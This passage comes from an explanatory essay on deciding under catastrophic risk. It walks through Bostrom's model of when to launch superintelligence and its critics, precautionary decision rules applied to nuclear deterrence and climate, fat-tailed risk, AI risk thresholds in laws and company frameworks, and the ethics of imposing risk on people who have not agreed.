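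How quickly it rises depends on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, the AI should run for 40 years. Consumption would then be 55 times as high, and the total risk of extinction would be one in three. If the benefit of extra consumption falls faster, as economists often assume, the AI should run for only four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is 5, already below 6, so the society should not run the AI at all on either assumption.

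Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, explains that the more cautious answer assumes satisfaction from consumption has a ceiling. Here the ceiling is 7, on a scale where life at today's American standard scores 6. If the alternative is to stay at that standard, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Houlden also considers a society that would grow 2% a year without the AI. In one case, this better baseline shortens the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

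The ceiling on the value of wealth doesn't apply to longer life, because extra years and extinction are both measured in lives. Jones finds that if AI reduces ordinary mortality, large risks of extinction can be acceptable even under the cautious assumption about wealth. This supports Bostrom's emphasis on medicine, but the comparison with surgery is much weaker for an AI that would make people rich without making them live much longer.

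### How long to wait

A heart patient may do well to postpone an operation if surgeons are getting better at it. Let p0 be the risk of catastrophe if superintelligence is launched today, and let r be the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, so that after t years it is p0 × e^(−rt). The wait that gives people now alive the longest life expectancy, according to Bostrom, is

t* = (1/r) ln[p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)].

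If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

The formula balances two effects of waiting slightly longer. Some people die who would have lived for centuries after a successful launch, but the launch becomes safer for everyone who remains. These effects cancel out, after allowing for the extra time people live before the launch, when the remaining risk is

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r).

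The level of risk at which people launch does not depend on p0, the initial risk. If p0 is higher, people wait longer for the risk to fall to that level.

Suppose the risk today is 20% and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. Then r = −ln(0.8), or about 0.223. With m0 = 1/40 and m1 = 1/1,400, the best wait is about 3.2 years, which lowers the risk at launch to 9.8%.

| Wait | Risk at launch | People now alive who survive until launch | Life expectancy today |
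|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% | 1,120 years |
| 1 year | 16% | 98% | 1,148 years |
| 3.2 years | 9.8% | 92% | 1,169 years |
| 5 years | 6.6% | 88% | 1,159 years |
| 10 years | 2.1% | 78% | 1,076 years |
| 20 years | 0.2% | 61% | 863 years |

Life expectancy changes slowly near the best date. Waiting five years instead of 3.2 lowers it by less than 1% but cuts the risk of killing everyone by a third, so even a slight reason to care about extinction for its own sake would favour a longer wait.

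The recommended wait gets shorter as safety work lowers the risk. After one year of work the risk is down to 16%, and the formula gives a further wait of 2.2 years. One reader worried that the launch would never come because each year the formula would give another three years, which would be true if nothing changed. Bostrom worries instead that people might keep putting off the launch anyway because they can't face it.

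Bostrom calculates the best wait for a wide range of cases, some of which are in this table.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

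The best wait is longest when safety progress is moderately fast, or when the starting risk is extremely high. Very slow progress usually makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. The risk remaining at launch may be surprisingly high. If the starting risk is 50% and safety work removes 1% of it each year, the best choice in this model is to launch at once, despite the 50% chance of catastrophe.

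### The death rate in the formula

The model exaggerates how many people die during a short wait because it assumes a constant death rate. If people live 40 more years on average, that rate is 2.5% a year, or about 200 million deaths in a population of eight billion. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. The actual rate is lower because most people are unlikely to die soon and much more likely to die when they are old.

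This matters because the harm done by a short wait depends on how many people die during it, not on how many will die in 2060. If we use the actual death rate in the worked example, with some increase as the present population ages, the best wait is seven or eight years instead of 3.2, and the risk at launch falls from about 10% to between 3% and 4%. So even someone who cares only about people now alive, and accepts all of Bostrom's other assumptions, should wait more than twice as long.

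The average also hides large differences between people. Old or ill people lose more by waiting than young, healthy people do.

### Impatience, better lives and the thousandth year

Some people care less about a year of life the further off it is. If each year counts about 3% less than the one before, most of the 1,400 years are worth very little today, while the years that people would lose in a catastrophe keep most of their value. Bostrom therefore finds that discounting lengthens the wait, as long as life after the launch is only longer and not better. The formula becomes

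t* = (1/r) ln[p0(m0 + ρ + r) / (m0 − m1)],

where ρ is the discount rate. In the worked example the wait rises only from 3.2 years to 3.7, and the risk at launch falls from 9.8% to 8.7%. Discounting makes a much bigger difference when safety progress is slow. With a 50% starting risk and progress of 1% a year, the best wait goes from nothing to 29 years.

People have a reason to hurry if life after the launch would also be better. If it would be twice as good, again with 3% discounting, the best wait in the worked example is 1.5 years, and the risk at launch is about 14%. Even if life afterwards were infinitely good, it would still be worth waiting nearly three weeks for the risk to fall from 20% to 19.8%, because the chance of reaching the new life would rise faster than its value declined. When life after the launch would be better by a large enough margin, discounting shortens the wait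 instead of lengthening it, because impatient people dislike postponing the better life.

People may also care less about their thousandth year than their fiftieth. Few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although it would leave their average remaining lifespan unchanged. Research on how people value length of life suggests that the value is proportional to length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. With a power of 0.74, Bostrom's middle setting, the wait lengthens from 1.5 years to about 2.7, and the risk at launch falls to about 11%.

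Bostrom also considers a stronger view, that someone who has lived about 70 years has had a full life and gains little from living longer. If so, the best wait would be significantly longer. Bostrom suspects that this view appeals to us mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and pain, which a successful superintelligence would relieve. Researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of one more year of life they would give up for excellent health, and over two thirds would give up no more than a month. This is good evidence that very old people still value their time, but much weaker evidence about how anyone would value a life of 1,400 years, which the 97% depends on.

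### Pausing late and testing first

In the models so far, safety work proceeds at a constant pace. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once researchers had the actual system to study, then slow down as they ran out of easy improvements. If so, the timing of a pause matters as well as its length.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system will be ready in five years. Until then, safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, so a 20% risk falls to about 11.8%. Once the system exists, researchers reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. With 3% discounting and life twice as good afterwards, the best pause is 3.6 months, which brings the risk down to 8.2%. At the earlier pace, the same pause would have reduced it only to 11.4%. The best pause is 1.3 years if the starting risk is 50% and three years if it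 is 80%.

This leads to the paper's most contentious result. If people in this scenario could skip the five years of development, and the starting risk were 20%, the best plan would be to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 10.5%. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the calculation assumes that researchers would make the same rapid progress without the five years of preparation. If they need that time to learn what to look for, hurrying loses part of the benefit of a late pause. The people who hurried to build the system must also be willing to pause once they have it.

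Safety tests let people respond to what they find. In Bostrom's version, the finished system's initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. One such test before any safety work would lower their average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20% if the system passed, or raise it to about 80% if it failed.

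Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait. Bostrom compares the best policy with tests to the best fixed pause without them. In a scenario where the system is ready today and safety progress soon slows to 5% a year, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.05 and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress slows only to 10% a year, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raise the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off with testing in both scenarios because those in charge can launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. As with a medical test, there is no benefit if they would launch whatever the result.

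### People die, but humanity need not

The comparison with surgery works best for one person at a time, because humanity does not have a fatal condition in the same sense that each of us does. More people are born each year than die, and if nothing else destroys us, humanity could outlast everyone now alive by thousands of years. A failed launch would prevent those future people from ever being born.

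On an impersonal view, then, the main cost of waiting is no longer ordinary death but the chance that something else causes extinction in the meantime. Bostrom showed in 2003 that on this view even a very long delay can be best if it makes extinction less likely. Bostrom's 2026 paper also summarises a model by Binder (2021), in which the only aim is for humanity to get safely past the development of superintelligence. The best time to launch is when the chance of success is growing at the same proportional rate as the background risk of extinction is eating away at it. If k is the yearly background risk and the danger of launching declines as before, this happens when the remaining risk is

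k / (k + r).

This is the formula for risk at launch in Bostrom's model, with humanity's death rate in place of a person's and no risk of extinction after a successful launch.

If the risk again starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, the best wait depends on the background risk of extinction. When the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best wait is 17 years, and the risk at launch is about 0.4%. When the background risk is 1% a year, it is about seven years, and the risk at launch is about 4%.

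The seven-year wait is close to the person-affecting answer once we use the actual death rate. People who disagree about the moral importance of future generations could therefore agree about timing if they thought the background risk was around 1% a year. If they thought it was much lower, their moral disagreement would lead them to very different waiting times.

Even a modest concern for future people can justify a much longer wait. A reader of Bostrom's paper reprogrammed the model, assuming people would sacrifice 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% starting risk and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%, and people could still expect to live 1,008 years.

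Critics asked why anyone should leave out future generations. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a faint hope of immortality, and that we would probably not be here if they had. Jan Kulveit objected that living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that Bostrom's calculation leaves out many such wishes. Bostrom answered that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, and that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk.

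Other readers defended the person-affecting view. One thought that counting everyone who might ever live makes the interests of the eight billion people now alive negligible, and called this "a ghastly moral stance". Bostrom suggested that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they weighed all possible future people equally. That seems true, but one can give future people some weight without weighing them equally, and anyone who gives them even a little has a reason to wait longer than Bostrom's formula implies.

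### Killing 97% to save the rest

The go/no-go rule has an unpleasant implication even for people now alive. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A reader of the forum version pointed out that a procedure certain to kill 97% of people would pass the test if it gave the remaining 3% lives of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, but almost everyone would consider the procedure an atrocity.

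The reader then argued that anyone who cares at all about the future should think the original gamble is even worse than the procedure, which leaves about 240 million survivors who could have children and rebuild. The gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy goes up, not when a risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out inequality and the declining value of extra years. He added that killing people might be morally different from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers were the same, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance beforehand.

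These replies let Bostrom reject the procedure, but they also limit how much the models can justify. If there are moral reasons to reject a massacre that raises average life expectancy, there may be similar reasons to reject a launch that does so. The objection also applies to the models with a waiting period. With a 50% starting risk and progress of 5% a year, the best time to launch in the basic model is when the risk has fallen to 32%, which gives a life expectancy of 774 years. A procedure that was certain to kill 32% of people at that moment would give the same life expectancy.

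A heart patient can accept a gamble like this because the same person makes the choice and faces the consequences. Nobody can accept one on behalf of eight billion people, which is part of Haggstrom's objection about consent.

### Whether there are safer cures

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the choice between building such AI now and never building it a "false dichotomy". Both have long warned about advanced AI, but they agree that it could be wonderful if people took the time to make it safe. In the meantime, they say, the sick and dying have better options. Researchers can continue to develop gene therapies and cancer vaccines, helped by AI systems that are built for narrow scientific tasks and don't become generally more capable than people. Those who die before the cures arrive can have their brains preserved, in the hope that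 later medicine will revive them.

This is an objection to premise 4, but Yudkowsky and Soares also reject most of the odds in Bostrom's tables. They expect that a superintelligence built in a rush would almost certainly kill everyone, including the people it was supposed to cure. If they are right, Bostrom's model also favours waiting. At a 99% starting risk, the best wait is about 16 years if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, and over 35 years if it removes 1%. If safety work makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch. So part of the disagreement is about which numbers to put into the model.

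The prospect of better medicine could also justify a longer wait, even before the medicine arrived. Suppose we became confident that the rate at which people decline with age would fall by 90% within five years. According to Bostrom, it might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because most people now alive could expect to live that long. That wait would lead to no more deaths than a wait of less than ten years would today.

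Brain preservation would also help by making some deaths during the wait reversible. If it worked for half the people who died, the 3.2-year wait in the worked example would roughly double.

Bostrom agrees that progress in anti-ageing research or brain preservation would be a reason to wait longer, but doubts that it will come soon. Anti-ageing research has moved slowly. Hardly anyone uses brain preservation, although Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that the technology has been good enough for decades. A civilisation that waits also risks a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which could kill a large share of the people it is waiting to save.

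One reader complained that Bostrom models the rate of safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely it is that medicine will greatly extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom replied with the doubts above and admitted he had no numbers. This is a serious gap, because that estimate could move the best time to launch superintelligence by decades.

### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls when superintelligence will arrive, and people who try to delay it may do so badly and make matters worse. The model is therefore not an argument for every real proposal to pause, even if a perfectly timed pause would help, or for racing when the optimal wait is short.

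Kulveit expected people to ignore this disclaimer and remember only the comparison with surgery and the advice to move swiftly. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. The paper's abstract makes the disclaimer easy to ignore, since it says without qualification that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery for a fatal condition. The version of the paper on Bostrom's website also says it is clear that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the forum version says this is only plausible.

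## Choosing when the odds are unknown or the loss is total

A break-even risk is useful only if we can estimate the actual risk, and nobody can do that reliably for some catastrophes. According to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, estimates of the probability of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. Supporters and opponents of a dangerous step can therefore each find an estimate that supports their position, for almost any break-even figure.

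Hellman, who applies the methods of nuclear power engineers to nuclear deterrence, argues that an estimate of the risk that deterrence will fail is useful even if it is off by a factor of ten or a hundred. A risk of 1% a year adds up to about 40% over 50 years, but if the risk is one in 100 million a year, we can reasonably worry about other things.

A total loss causes a different problem, because nobody gets to try again. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, compares a guaranteed four dollars with a coin toss that pays ten dollars for heads and nothing for tails. Over hundreds of tosses, the gamble is almost sure to pay more, so bold and cautious people should both take it. They can reasonably disagree about whether to take it just once. A decision that might end in human extinction is like the single toss.

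### One decision, five rules

During the Cold War, the American philosopher Gregory Kavka considered a superpower deciding whether to keep its nuclear weapons. Keeping them to deter its rival carried some risk of nuclear war, while giving them up carried a greater risk of domination by the rival, which Kavka considered the lesser disaster. The figures below are invented and ignore complications such as a nuclear attack on a disarmed country.

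| Policy | Possible disaster | Value of the disaster | Chance of the disaster | Value if there is no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weapons | Nuclear war | −100 | 20% | 0 |
| Disarm | Domination by the rival | −40 | 60% | 0 |

Philosophers have proposed several rules for choices like this.

- Expected value: choose the option with the highest probability-weighted total.
- Maximin: compare only the worst outcome of each option, and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.
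- The core precautionary principle: use maximin, but only when four conditions hold.
- Disaster avoidance: when the disasters are of similar size, choose the option with the lowest probability of ending in one.
- Risk-weighted expected utility: calculate an average, as with expected value, but give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would.

| Rule | Keep the weapons | Disarm | Better option |
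|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −20 | −24 | Keep |
| Maximin | −100 | −40 | Disarm |
| Core precautionary principle | | | Does not apply |
| Disaster avoidance | 20% | 60% | Keep |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | −36 | −33.6 | Disarm |

So people who agree on every figure can still disagree about what to do. The expected-value answer also changes if the chance of war is above 24% instead of 20%, and nobody can estimate the chance of a nuclear war that precisely.

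### Preparing for the worst case

Maximin is appealing when the odds are unknown because it doesn't need probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows why few people accept it as a general rule. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. That would be absurd if the better outcome had a 99% chance of happening.

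The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify the cases in which maximin is reasonable. The principle in *A core precautionary principle* (2006) draws on work by John Rawls and applies maximin only under these conditions:

1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate would be extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
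3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. The principle doesn't apply to the table because the table gives probabilities. Removing them wouldn't help much, because Rawls's reasoning assumes that people can live with the minimum that maximin guarantees, and in the table that minimum is domination by a hostile power.

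Suppose the country could instead build a conventional defence that was certain to prevent both disasters, at a cost of 25 on the same scale. Maximin, disaster avoidance and risk-weighted utility would all favour building it. Gardiner's principle would too, if the odds were unknown and the country could afford it and cared little about saving the money. Expected value would favour keeping the weapons, because −20 is better than −25. Most of the precautionary rules agree when there is a safe option, so the hard cases are those without one.

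The treatment argument usually fails Gardiner's second condition, because a dying patient cares a great deal about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Using the principle against Bostrom's gamble therefore requires arguing that ordinary lives and deaths are an acceptable minimum, and that people should care relatively little about living for centuries. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether any single principle of this kind matches our intuitions, and argues that several different precautionary practices from navigation do better.

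### When every option can end in disaster

Kavka argued in 1980 that neither expected value nor maximin suited the choice between deterrence and disarmament. Governments couldn't calculate an expected value because they had no reliable figures for the chances of war or domination, or for how bad each would be. Maximin would require them to disarm however remote the risk of war was, and however likely disarming was to lead to domination.

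But they might still know that war would be worse than domination, and that domination after disarming was more likely than war under deterrence. Kavka's disaster avoidance principle requires little more than these two comparisons. It applies to a one-off choice in which the disasters are of roughly the same order of magnitude and the differences between the non-disastrous outcomes are small by comparison. Kavka concluded that nuclear deterrence was permissible, at least when judged by its consequences.

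The principle has some appeal in medicine too. Suppose one drug for a painful disease kills one patient in 1,000, and another paralyses one in five. Many patients would choose the first without working out exactly how much worse death is than paralysis.

A little algebra shows when this shortcut is safe. Let p be the chance of war if the country keeps its weapons and W how bad war would be. Let q be the chance of domination if it disarms and D how bad domination would be. Keeping the weapons is better in expectation when pW < qD, or

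q/p > W/D.

Minimising the probability of disaster therefore gives the same answer as maximising expected value as long as the lesser disaster is more likely by a larger factor than the greater one is worse. In the table, domination is three times as likely as war and war is 2.5 times as bad as domination, so both rules favour keeping the weapons. If war were five times as bad, keeping the weapons would still have the lower probability of disaster, but its expected value would be −40, against −24 for disarming.

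Kavka requires the disasters to be of similar size in order to exclude cases where one is far worse than the other. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Kavka had set a similar condition for when a country may threaten a retaliation that would be wrong to carry out. The harms threatened and prevented both had to be very large and roughly equal. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka instead required that a rational weighing of the probabilities and harms substantially favour the threat. The later version is safer, but it brings back some of the calculation that disaster avoidance was supposed to make unnecessary.

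Critics of deterrence mostly argued that the two disasters differed greatly in size. *Immoral Risks* (Lackey 1985) repeats an earlier claim that a two-sided nuclear war arising from deterrence would cause at least fifteen times as many casualties as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. If only casualties mattered, disarming would then be better unless it made an attack more than fifteen times as likely as war under deterrence. Lackey also held that deterrence was justified only if it was almost certain to work. Kavka replied that the acceptable risk depends on how bad the attack that deterrence prevents would be, as well as how bad the retaliation would be.

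*Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (McMahan, 1986) gives the fullest version of the opposing case. McMahan argues that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination even for people in the West, most of whom would find life under Soviet rule worth living. Those who preferred death could still choose it, whereas a nuclear war would give no choice to those who wanted to live. But the argument depends mainly on future generations. A war that ended humanity would prevent them from existing, while domination would mean they lived under a bad government, perhaps only for a time.

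McMahan would accept a policy that makes a very bad outcome less likely and a much less bad one more likely, provided the second change is not significantly larger than the first. In the table, disarming reduces the chance of war by 20 percentage points but raises the chance of domination by 60, so it does not meet this condition. But McMahan adds that the more important it is to prevent war, the larger the increase we should accept. Anyone who thinks the war could cause extinction, and that future people count, could accept an increase in the chance of domination much more than three times as large as the reduction in the chance of war.

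Both sides also need to know how each policy would affect the odds. McMahan concedes that if deterrence had already made war very unlikely, disarming could reduce that risk only slightly while making domination much more likely. But he thought the risk of war was substantial, citing false alarms, the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and new weapons that would give each side a reason to strike first. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* warns that analysts often don't know whether a measure such as reducing arsenals would raise or lower the risk. Disaster avoidance doesn't help then either, because it requires knowing which option is more likely to end in disaster. McMahan concludes only that disarming would be better than the existing policy, and he allows that a small arsenal that deterred only nuclear attack might be better than both.

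Ministers who fear that an enemy will build a dangerous technology first face a similar choice. If building it risks human extinction and holding back risks foreign rule, the disasters are probably too different in size for Kavka's principle to justify racing. Racing would be easier to justify if the rival's project were just as likely to kill everyone.

A strict rule of minimising the probability of catastrophe also has a logical problem, which the philosopher Martin Peterson pointed out in 2006. Suppose two policies each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe. The first has a 90% chance of leading to poverty and a 9% chance of leading to prosperity, and the second reverses those figures. Under Peterson's version of the rule, the two policies are equally good because they are equally likely to end in catastrophe, but the second is obviously better. Stewart (2024) shows in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*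 that this conflict remains even if people can't compare all the probabilities or all the outcomes.

Even if other considerations could break ties, the rule would still let a one-in-a-billion difference in the risk of catastrophe outweigh any amount of poverty. Most defenders of precautionary rules accept some trade-offs to avoid this result, but *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* argues that these trade-offs cause other problems.

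### Giving worse outcomes more weight

Buchak's theory, developed in a 2013 book, falls between expected value and maximin. An option's value is the value of its worst outcome plus each successive improvement on it, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that improvement. The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², good outcomes get less weight than their probabilities and bad ones get more.

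With r(p) = p², the 80% chance of avoiding war in the table counts as 0.8² = 64%, so keeping the weapons is worth −100 + 0.64 × 100 = −36. The 40% chance of avoiding domination counts as 16%, so disarming is worth −40 + 0.16 × 40 = −33.6. The weight on war nearly doubles, from 20% to 36%, while the weight on domination rises from 60% to 84%. Disarming is now the better choice, though it wouldn't be if domination were bad enough. Buchak's cautious person may value the outcomes exactly as other people do, unlike the lung cancer patients for whom each extra year of life was worth less than the last.

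Buchak applies the theory to a simplified climate policy. Unrestricted emissions carry a 5% risk of a catastrophe worth −10,000 to future people, and are otherwise worth 500. Limiting emissions cuts the risk to 1% and is otherwise worth 0. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected value, at −25 compared with −100. With r(p) = p^2.5, which gives the worse half of the possibilities nearly five times the weight of the better half, limiting emissions has the higher value, at about −248 compared with −764.

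That is close to the most cautious attitude Buchak considers reasonable. Buchak thinks maximin is too cautious because it gives good possibilities no weight. Buchak argues that we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, and that we know very little about the attitudes of future people.

The theory handles the irreversibility of a catastrophe better than it handles unknown odds, since its formula still requires probabilities. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that caution about bad outcomes is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown odds. That may be right, but a government that doesn't know whether the risk is 1% or 30% will still get very different answers depending on which it assumes.

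### The charge that precaution forbids everything

A strong version of the precautionary principle calls for regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this would paralyse us, because regulation has risks too. Banning a new drug may harm the patients it would have cured, so the principle forbids both banning the drug and allowing it.

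The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Alan Randall argues that most precautionary principles cover only severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Daniel Steel's version of the principle requires a precautionary rule to specify a harm, how much evidence of it is needed, and what to do about it, without forbidding the precaution it recommends. If several precautions meet these requirements, we should choose the cheapest. Steel suggests setting a safety target first, then requiring the least evidence that avoids contradictory advice.

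The rule "do nothing that might cause human extinction" forbids launching superintelligence, but it also forbids waiting, because an engineered pandemic might kill everyone in the meantime. Steel would require stronger evidence until the rule no longer forbids both. This works if the evidence for one danger is much better than the evidence for the other. If both are equally credible, we face Kavka's problem again and have to compare the chances and sizes of the two disasters.

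In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein accepts that we sometimes can't assign probabilities, and that eliminating the worst case is then tempting. His narrower objection is that doing so may impose large costs, create new and equally uncertain risks, or rule out "miracles". A cure for ageing would surely count as one, so Bostrom's argument is an instance of this objection.

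### Weitzman and the thick tail

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that the worst possibilities could outweigh everything else in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even if they were very unlikely. Whether they do depends on how quickly probability falls as disasters get worse. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing $1 billion, and each loss ten times as large is only a fifth as likely. The first possibility adds $100 million to the expected loss, the next $200 million and the one after that $400 million, so the total grows without limit. If each larger loss were a twentieth as likely, the additions would halve each time and total $200 million. Economists say a distribution has a thick or fat tail when probability falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

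Weitzman was writing about climate change. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, and uncertainty about the range of possible responses thickens the tail. Nobody can lose more than everything, so Weitzman's result also needs the assumption, common in economic models, that the harm from losing a little more grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under these conditions, there is no limit to what people should give up today to guarantee a little extra consumption in the future.

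Weitzman did not take the infinity literally, and suggested limiting it by the value people put on survival. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the result holds only in special conditions, and that people don't behave as though the loss were infinite, since they accept small risks of death for modest benefits. The infinity disappears if we set any finite limit on how bad a catastrophe can be. This is a strong objection to the theorem, but the tail may still be important, because the answer may now depend mostly on where we set the limit.

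Suppose we value each of eight billion lives at $10 million. A one-in-a-million risk of human extinction then has an expected cost of $80 billion. If we also count a thousand times as many future people, the expected cost is about $80 trillion, most of the world's annual output. Broome (2013) argues in *A small chance of disaster* that an unlikely disaster may be the most important consideration in a decision, but that we can't know whether it is without a moral judgement about how bad the disaster would be.

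Formal methods can also make people too relaxed about catastrophic risks. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, found that standard utility theory can cap the benefit of preventing a catastrophe, and that this cap falls in proportion to the catastrophe's probability. Policymakers who follow the theory may then fail to prevent catastrophes they could have prevented quite cheaply.

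Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that it may be wrong to prevent all of several catastrophes even if preventing each one alone is worth its cost. For example, a society might be willing to give up 40% of its income to prevent any one of three catastrophes, but preventing all three at that price would take 120% of its income.

### Putting a number on tolerable risk

Regulators have to act before philosophers agree on a rule, and in some industries they have set limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable" and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable".

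These limits make more sense for accidents that kill some people than for ones that could kill everyone. A one in 10,000 chance each year that all eight billion of us die amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year, and even a one in a million chance amounts to 8,000. Arthur Compton reportedly set a limit of about three in a million for the chance that the first atomic bomb would destroy the world, which by the same arithmetic is not obviously cautious.

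Nuclear engineers can at least calculate whether a plant is within its limit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces their method to a 1975 American study of reactor safety, which broke a large accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined the estimates. The method works when engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that it works poorly for advanced AI, which operates in open-ended conditions and can fail in ways that are hard to notice.

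Recent AI laws in California and New York define a catastrophe by its size but set no limit on its probability. They cover risks of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. Companies have mostly done the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that no developer it examined expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set a numerical threshold for misuse of its models, but none for losing control of them.

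*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to derive common limits for AI misuse from expected harm. For each kind of misuse, it estimates how much harm would occur without AI, then how much AI would add, based on indicators such as a model's scores on standard tests. For biological weapons, it finds too little evidence to support any figure.

Measuring only the risk that AI adds can allow the total risk to grow too large. Mature industries usually judge risk against a stable baseline, but an AI developer may compare a new model with those its competitors have already released. If each of ten releases seems to add negligible risk compared with the one before, all ten may be judged acceptable even as their combined risk becomes intolerable.

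Limits on expected harm also don't settle the dispute about rules. Such limits treat a one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people the same as the certain death of eight. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths, or who gives worse outcomes extra weight as Buchak does, would want a stricter limit on the extinction risk.

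## Risking the lives of people who have not agreed

The woman who takes a dangerous cancer drug risks only her own life, and she can refuse. A government or company that takes a step with a 5% chance of killing everyone risks eight billion other lives. Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for exposing other people to a chance of harm they have not agreed to.

Everyone puts the lives of people who have not agreed at risk, for instance by driving. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, points out that a right against every risk that others create would drastically restrict what anyone could do, but that a moral theory based on rights can't ignore these risks. We need a rule that allows driving and forbids playing Russian roulette on strangers. It should also give sensible answers about a vaccine that fails for a few children, aircraft that occasionally crash on people who never fly,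 and a project that has a 5% chance of killing everyone but would otherwise bring enormous benefits.

It isn't obvious what is wrong with imposing a risk if the feared outcome never happens. Steigleder discusses an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry about a toxin in workplace air that makes a quarter of the men exposed to it ill. Each man's constitution may already determine whether he will fall ill. If so, the 25% reflects our ignorance of who will get ill, and a man who was never going to get ill has lost nothing. Perry still thinks that exposing the men may infringe their rights. Another legal scholar, Claire Finkelstein, holds that a risk is itself a harm. The fear that risks cause can't explain the wrong in every case, because people often don't know about the risks they run.

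Whether imposing a risk wrongs people even if the harm never happens matters for extinction, because a failure would leave nobody alive to complain. If a risk wrongs people only when the harm happens, a company that risked everyone's life and avoided disaster would have done nothing wrong.

### Rights and compensation

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asks why people shouldn't be free to do anything to others as long as they pay full compensation afterwards. Part of the answer is that people may be afraid even if they know they will be compensated. You can relax if you know that somebody may take your car next month and pay you in full for the inconvenience, but you will probably still dread having your arm broken, even if you would be paid $500 more than enough to make up for it. People whose arms were never broken would also be afraid, and nobody would compensate them for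 that fear.

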